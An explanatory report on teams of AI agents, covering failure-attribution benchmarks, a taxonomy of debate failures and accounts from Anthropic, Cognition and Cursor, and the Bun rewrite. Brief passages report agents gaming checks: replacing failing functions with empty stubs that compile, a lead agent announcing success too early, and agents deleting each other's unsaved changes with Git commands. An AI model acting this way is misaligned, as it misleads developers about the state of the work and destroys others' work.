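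A model can also name the right agent without understanding what went wrong. On Magentic-One, GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). Magentic-One's web-browsing agent makes the decisive error more often than any other agent, so a model can often be right just by blaming it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a simple program that looks for error messages, repetition and changes of subject. The program named the right Magentic-One agent in 65.5% of cases, compared with 50.0% for GPT-4o, and both found the right step in 17.2%. On the generated teams, GPT-4o found the right step more than twice as often as the program.

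These methods are more reliable across many runs than on a single run. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failure across Magentic-One's runs. A developer could use that finding to decide which agent to improve first, even though the explanation of any particular failure might be wrong.

Who&When Pro, a newer dataset, avoids the uncertainty of human labels by planting an error in a successful run and keeping the run only if it then fails. It contains 12,326 runs from 15 frameworks, according to *ReCast* (2026). *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) used only the multi-agent runs because finding the error in single-agent runs had become almost too easy to serve as a test. This suggests that using multiple agents makes failures harder to diagnose, at least when the errors are planted.

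Looking for one decisive error may also oversimplify a failure. TRAIL contains 841 errors in 148 runs, an average of about 5.7 per run, according to *CatchBench* (2026). Correcting the first error in a run does not guarantee that the system would have avoided the rest.

### How discussions go wrong

In October 2026, Pitre and colleagues published a taxonomy of failures in debates between agents. They built it from 3,211 failed debates on subjects including medicine, finance, ethics and programming. Language models summarised each debate and grouped the problems into six broad categories, each divided into more specific types. To check the taxonomy, people described the failures in 200 debates before seeing it, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of the specific types.

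Most of the 500 successful debates used for comparison also contained errors. The table gives the share of debates with each kind of problem.

| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Failure to correct an error | 37% | 94% |
| Poor group decision | 51% | 93% |
| Poor coordination | 14% | 53% |
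| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

The first two rows suggest that failed teams correct fewer of their reasoning mistakes but do not make more of them. Some of the other differences are almost true by definition, since a group that keeps a wrong view of the question to the end will usually give a wrong answer. The model that labelled the successful debates had no information about how they ended, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

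The types of error also changed during the debates. In the first round, most were mistakes by individual agents. In the second, after the agents had read each other's answers, reasoning errors became less common, but the agents agreed on wrong answers more often. Pitre and colleagues therefore recommend checking the evidence before the agents settle on an answer.

They emphasise that a wrong majority usually stays wrong, but their figures also show a benefit from debate. The first majority was right in about 39% of debates and the final answer in about 56%. Debate corrected a wrong majority in 20.7% of debates and replaced a right one with a wrong answer in 3.6%. Corrections were more common than new errors on five of the six question sets for which they report this comparison. The exception was ethics, where debate corrected 3.3% and introduced errors in 12.3%.

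Debate did better here than in Choi and colleagues' study, possibly because some of these teams could look up new evidence. On the medical questions, the initial majority answer was right only 7% of the time. This may be because many agents declined to answer at first, which would exaggerate the gain from debate.

Pitre and colleagues also compared teams that differed in only one respect on the same questions. Letting agents retrieve documents reduced failures from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven had no significant effect on failures, although the larger teams made fewer reasoning errors and more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. A hierarchy made the group change its answer less often but did not reduce failures overall. The agents ran on open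 models, many of them small, and exchanged answers in debates instead of working on files or software, so these results may not apply to teams that divide a long task.

Some failures are predictable. Pitre and colleagues trained a small statistical model to warn of a problem one round before it began, using only the agents' answers, how often they changed them and how confident they were. In 66% of debates, the model correctly predicted whether the group would agree too early, while never giving a warning would have been correct in 56%. For failure to recover after an agent answered "unknown", the model was correct in 89% of debates, compared with 69% for never giving a warning. They have not yet tested whether acting on these warnings would improve the final answers.

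## Teams of agents in real use

Within a day of each other in June 2025, Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, advised developers not to build multi-agent systems, and Anthropic described one that its customers were already using. Less than a year later, Cognition was running teams of agents too, and by July 2026 much larger teams had written a C compiler and a database. The companies' accounts cover costs and failures that benchmarks leave out. But the companies choose what to publish, and none reports how a single agent did with the same budget.

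### Anthropic's research system

Claude's Research feature answers questions that need a wide search. A lead agent plans the work and saves the plan outside its context, because the software cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates helper agents that search in parallel and report back. The lead agent decides whether to search further, and a final agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources.

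According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 helpers beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's own test. This gain is presumably relative, so the score could have risen from 10% to 19%, or from 40% to 76%. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team split the list among its helpers and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

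The team also had many more tokens to use. Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic considers this the main reason that teams work. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. This correlation doesn't show that a single agent would have caught up if it had been allowed to continue. Switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 also improved performance more than giving Sonnet 3.7 twice as many tokens did.

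Anthropic's engineers, quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2025), say that at first their lead agent created 50 helpers for simple questions. Agents also searched endlessly for sources that did not exist and distracted each other with too many updates. The engineers dealt with these problems mostly by rewriting prompts. Each helper now gets an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its part of the task. The lead agent starts three to five helpers at once, which, together with parallel tool calls, cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. People who tested the system also noticed that agents tended to choose websites written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and other authoritative sources, a fault that no agent had reported.

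At the time, Anthropic thought most programming was a poor fit for teams, because it has fewer parts that agents can do separately and because agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time.

### Cognition's objection

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, made a stronger case against teams. In jxnl's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), he compares dividing a task among agents to a game of telephone. MetaGPT's developers had made the same comparison, but Yan recommends using a single agent with a well-managed context. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of his essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, anyone who does divide a task should pass on the full trace of the earlier work instead of a single message.

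Even full traces leave a second problem, because every action settles questions that nobody wrote down. Yan's example is a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One agent might draw the background in blocky pixel art while another draws the bird with smooth shading. Both have followed their instructions, but neither could have found the other's choice in a trace because they were working at the same time. The agent that assembles the game then receives two parts that don't match. Pairs of agents in *CooperBench* failed in much the same way.

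Anthropic's research system mostly avoids this problem because its helper agents only read. Two agents can search the web at the same time without making contradictory changes, and the lead agent combines what they find. The two companies therefore disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of a later article by Cognition, notes that both had identified read-only agents as the first good use for a team.

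### One writer and several advisers

In April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that it had built several multi-agent processes into Devin. According to Cognition's website, Yan now thinks that a narrower class of teams works, those in which several agents contribute ideas but only one at a time changes the code.

The most successful of these designs adds a reviewer. Devin writes a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program, and a second agent looks for bugs in it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe, such as logic errors or security holes. It starts without any of Devin's context, which seems to contradict Yan's earlier advice to share everything. Cognition says this helps because Devin has worked for hours and filled its context with commands, errors and abandoned ideas, and models make worse decisions in long contexts. The reviewer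 reads only the changes and whatever code it needs to understand them. It may also question an unsafe request from the user that Devin carried out.

A reviewer with so little context will also object to things the user asked for. The writing agent therefore compares the reviewer's comments with its own instructions and decides which to act on. This answers the original objection fairly well, because the reviewer can be wrong about the user's intentions without leaving a conflicting decision in the code. The published figures are less informative than they look because they don't include the number of false alarms, or how many of the same bugs Devin would have found by checking its own work in a fresh context.

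A second design, called the "smart friend", gave mixed results. A small, fast model did the work and could consult a larger one when it had difficulty. Cognition's own SWE-1.5 was too weak to be the small model, because it often failed to recognise when it needed help or what to ask. Its successor did better but still not well enough. The design worked when both models were strong, and the choice between them then depended on which was better at a particular job, such as debugging or writing tests. But using two strong models saves much less money. ZenML reports that Cognition now sees this as a training problem and plans to train future models for such exchanges.

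The third design is closer to what Yan originally opposed. A manager agent divides up work that might take a person a week, and several copies of Devin do the parts in parallel, each on its own virtual machine. Because several agents are writing at once, the manager has to divide the task so that their decisions don't conflict. Cognition has not fully solved this, and one open question is how an agent that discovers something important can tell the agents whose work should change as a result. The company calls looser networks, in which agents negotiate freely with each other, "mostly a distraction".

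### Sixteen agents and a compiler

In the largest published projects, many agents wrote a program together. The table summarizes four of these projects. SQLite is a widely used database, and Bun is a program that runs JavaScript.

| Project | Agents | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (Anthropic) | 16 | two weeks | just under $20,000 | 100,000 lines; can compile Linux |
| Web browser (Cursor) | hundreds at once | about a week | trillions of tokens, with related projects | over a million lines; a proof of concept |
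| SQLite rebuilt in Rust (Cursor) | as many as the planners created | compared at four hours, then continued | $1,339 to $10,565 | all four combinations of models eventually passed every test |
| Bun, translated from Zig to Rust (Anthropic) | 64 | 11 days | about $165,000 | over a million lines; passed its tests on six platforms |

The compiler's agents had no orchestrator and could not send each other messages. Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that each agent worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the software that kept the shared copy of the code, made the second one choose another. After finishing, the agent merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted the file.

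Each new session started with an empty context, so Carlini told the agents to keep progress notes. Agents stuck on a bug often listed the approaches that had failed. Much of the team's shared state was in files that any agent could read, instead of being scattered across 16 contexts as it would have been in a conversation.

Dividing the work among 16 agents worked well while hundreds of tests were failing, because each agent could work on a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so the team was no faster than a single agent.

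Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to divide the task among the agents. A script chose most of the kernel's files at random and compiled them with GCC, then compiled the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If not, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault. Because each agent had a different selection of files, each could work on a different bug. Some files worked separately and failed only in pairs, which required a further search.

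The finished compiler passes 99% of most compiler test suites and can build several large programs, but it has serious limits. Its own assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a program that runs, were still unreliable. The programs it produces are slower than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations turned off. It relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own version was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking what already worked. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026).

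The base model accounts for part of the result. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models, and Claude Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but, unlike the one from Opus 4.6, could not compile any large real program. Carlini did not run a single Opus 4.6 agent for comparison, which might have taken months to use the same two billion input tokens. The project therefore shows what a team can do in two weeks, but not what a single agent would have achieved with more time.

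### Cursor's agents learn to divide the work

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, tried several designs that failed before finding one that worked. At first, all the agents had equal status and used one shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, but agents kept the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three. Carlini's agents used locks without this trouble, probably because each lock covered only one task and so did not block the whole team.

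A version without locks was more robust, but nobody was in charge. The agents avoided difficult tasks and made many small, safe changes that produced little progress.

Lin then gave the agents different roles. One intermediate design in *Towards self-driving codebases* had a single lead agent that planned, explored, assigned tasks, reviewed code, merged changes and judged whether the work was finished. This agent began to stop at random, do the workers' jobs itself and announce success too early. The final design separates planning from writing code. A planner is responsible for the whole goal and can create further planners for parts of it. Workers each complete one task on their own copy of the code and never communicate with each other. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a report that includes its doubts, findings and departures from the plan, details that a short summary tends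 to lose.

The browser project used this structure and reached about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour. Lin had at first required the whole program to be correct before every commit, so one typo could stop every agent, and many got in each other's way trying to fix it. Letting small errors through worked better, because other agents soon repaired them and the error rate stayed low and steady. MAKER, by contrast, allowed no error past any of its million steps. The difference makes sense because a broken program produces an error message that any later agent can see, while a wrong move in MAKER's puzzle would have become the next agent's starting point.

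Mistakes in the instructions were harder to repair. An early request to implement web standards led agents to work on features that hardly anyone uses, and the structure of the first simple browser could not be extended into a complete one. Lin's team never intended the browser for outside use, and later conceded that it fell far short of polished software.

### Two versions of the same team

Cursor's next project is better evidence, because it compared an old and a new version of the system on the same task, with the same models and time limit. Both had to rebuild SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual, without the original code, its tests or the internet. The agents did not know which tests would decide their score. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* reports that after four hours the new version passed 73% to 85% of those tests and the old version 11% to 77%, depending on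 the models.

The runs with Grok 4.5 differed most. The old version did so badly that Lin's team paused it within two hours.

| Grok 4.5 building SQLite | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 in under two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages in the program | 54 | 9 |

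A merge conflict occurs when two agents have changed the same lines in different ways. Lin gives one result for each combination of version and models, so chance may explain some of the difference in scores, but it is unlikely to explain a seventyfold difference in conflicts. The number of commits is a poor measure of progress. This also matters for other reports, such as Willison's, which cites 29,684 commits in three weeks for an official emulator of Amazon's cloud services written by a very large team of agents.

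Yan had predicted many of the old version's problems. Planners that had no information about each other built the same component in different ways, and the program ended up with three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. Other planners had that information but kept reversing each other's changes.

Cursor's remedy was to make the decisions explicit and give each one a single owner. A planner must now settle design questions before it delegates, so that two branches of the work don't decide the same question separately. Agents record these decisions in shared documents. Code that depends on a decision links to the document that records it, and the compiler checks the link. If two documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them, and the links show which code has to change. In the Flappy Bird example, the planner would choose pixel art and record that choice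 before another agent drew the bird.

Other changes dealt with problems that rarely arise in human teams. Hundreds of agents each added a few lines to the same files, which grew too large to work on. Workers can now flag such a file and have an outside agent split it up. Agents also avoided changing central parts of the program, even when these were wrong. The new rules let an agent break such code on purpose if it leaves a comment explaining why, and the resulting compiler errors lead other agents to the comment.

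In January, Lin had removed an agent that merged all changes, because it held up hundreds of worker agents, and had written that workers could resolve conflicts themselves. By July, the team had found that workers were bad at this and usually overwrote the other agent's change or gave up their own. A neutral agent now steps in, but only when there is a conflict.

The choice of models affected cost more than quality. With GPT-5.5 in every role, the project cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. With Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 for the workers, it cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. A cheaper model seems able to handle the decisions left after careful planning. The most expensive run, at $20,057, used Claude Fable 5 "solo", according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. "Solo" appears to mean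 that one model filled all the roles, not that a single agent did the work, so the experiment compares two ways of organising a team and does not show whether a team was necessary.

The tests check whether the database answers queries correctly. They provide little evidence about matters such as recovery after a power failure, so passing them does not make the result a replacement for SQLite. Lin also writes that the company has not yet analysed the code in depth.

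### Sixty-four agents translate Bun

Bun already worked when its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each common pattern, and saved the result as a guide for all the agents. He tried the process on three files before starting on the other 1,445. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. As at Cognition, the reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning. In one case, they noticed that new code, which had compiled without errors,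 freed memory that another part of the program was still using.

Cursor tried some reviewers that saw everything the worker had done, others that saw only its output or only the finished code, and others built on different models. None caught everything, but combining them helped. This fits the finding that models share many errors, since two reviewers are less likely to miss the same error if they see different information or use different models. Neither company has published how many errors each kind of reviewer missed.

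Sumner also had several false starts. Within two minutes, agents working in the same folder were hiding and deleting each other's unsaved changes with Git commands, so he banned those commands and divided the 64 agents among four folders. Later, he told the agents to make every part of the program compile, and some of them replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones that compiled but did nothing. He changed the reviewers' prompt to make them reject any workaround that needed a long justification, and the problem disappeared within hours.

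The decisive check was Bun's existing test suite, which had about a million assertions. Sumner's developers had written it in TypeScript, so it worked just as well for the Rust version. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and the whole suite passed on Linux a day and a half later.

### Why these projects suited a team

All the successful projects had parts that agents could work on separately, such as a failing test, a file to translate or a group of compiler errors. When the parts ran out, as they did with the Linux kernel, extra agents did not help until someone found another way to divide the work. The projects also kept the code, the notes and the record of who was doing what in shared files, which remained as agents constantly joined and left.

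The most important condition was probably a reliable test of whether the work was correct. Each of the three programs with strong results copied the behaviour of existing software, so the right answer was known in advance. Carlini had GCC, Cursor had SQLite's published tests and Sumner had the original Bun. The browser was the weakest result, and Lin mentions a judge agent for it but no comparable set of tests. Carlini writes that the check has to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

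The developer kiankyars (2026) reached much the same conclusions with a small team that also built a version of SQLite. Parallel work helped only when tasks had strict boundaries. The shared notes were as much a part of the system as the code, but they became enormous. Cursor avoids this by limiting the length of the guide that its agents write for each other, which forces them to decide what to keep.

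The report on electric bicycles would meet only some of these conditions. Agents can research sales and regulations separately and record their decisions, such as which countries to count, in a shared document. But no test suite can check the choice of competitors, and there is no earlier report that the new one must match. A team would still need a person or another model to judge the most important parts.

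### How much the agents do without a person

These projects needed few people, but those people did a lot of work. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the environment around the agents. The $20,000 for the compiler covers the model's tokens, not his time. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output for problems and changing the process that caused them. In *Genie Lessons*, Beck argues more generally that teams of programming agents often move the work of coordination from the system to the engineer, who would rather describe a result and learn whether it is feasible and what it would cost.

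According to The Decoder, a study from late 2025 found that 68% of agents in production completed at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% completed fewer than five. The number of steps is not a measure of how many agents a system has, since a single agent can take hundreds of steps while a team may take only ten in total. The low counts do suggest that developers were relying on people to stop errors from accumulating.

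*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in use, and interviewed 20 teams behind such systems. It found that practitioners make agents reliable mainly through the design of the whole system rather than through new algorithms. That agrees with the accounts from Anthropic, Cognition and Cursor, where most improvements came from better tests, clearer boundaries and rules about who may change what. But the survey is a year old, and the models behind the compiler, the SQLite copies and the new Bun came later, so agents may now work longer between interventions than its respondents allowed.
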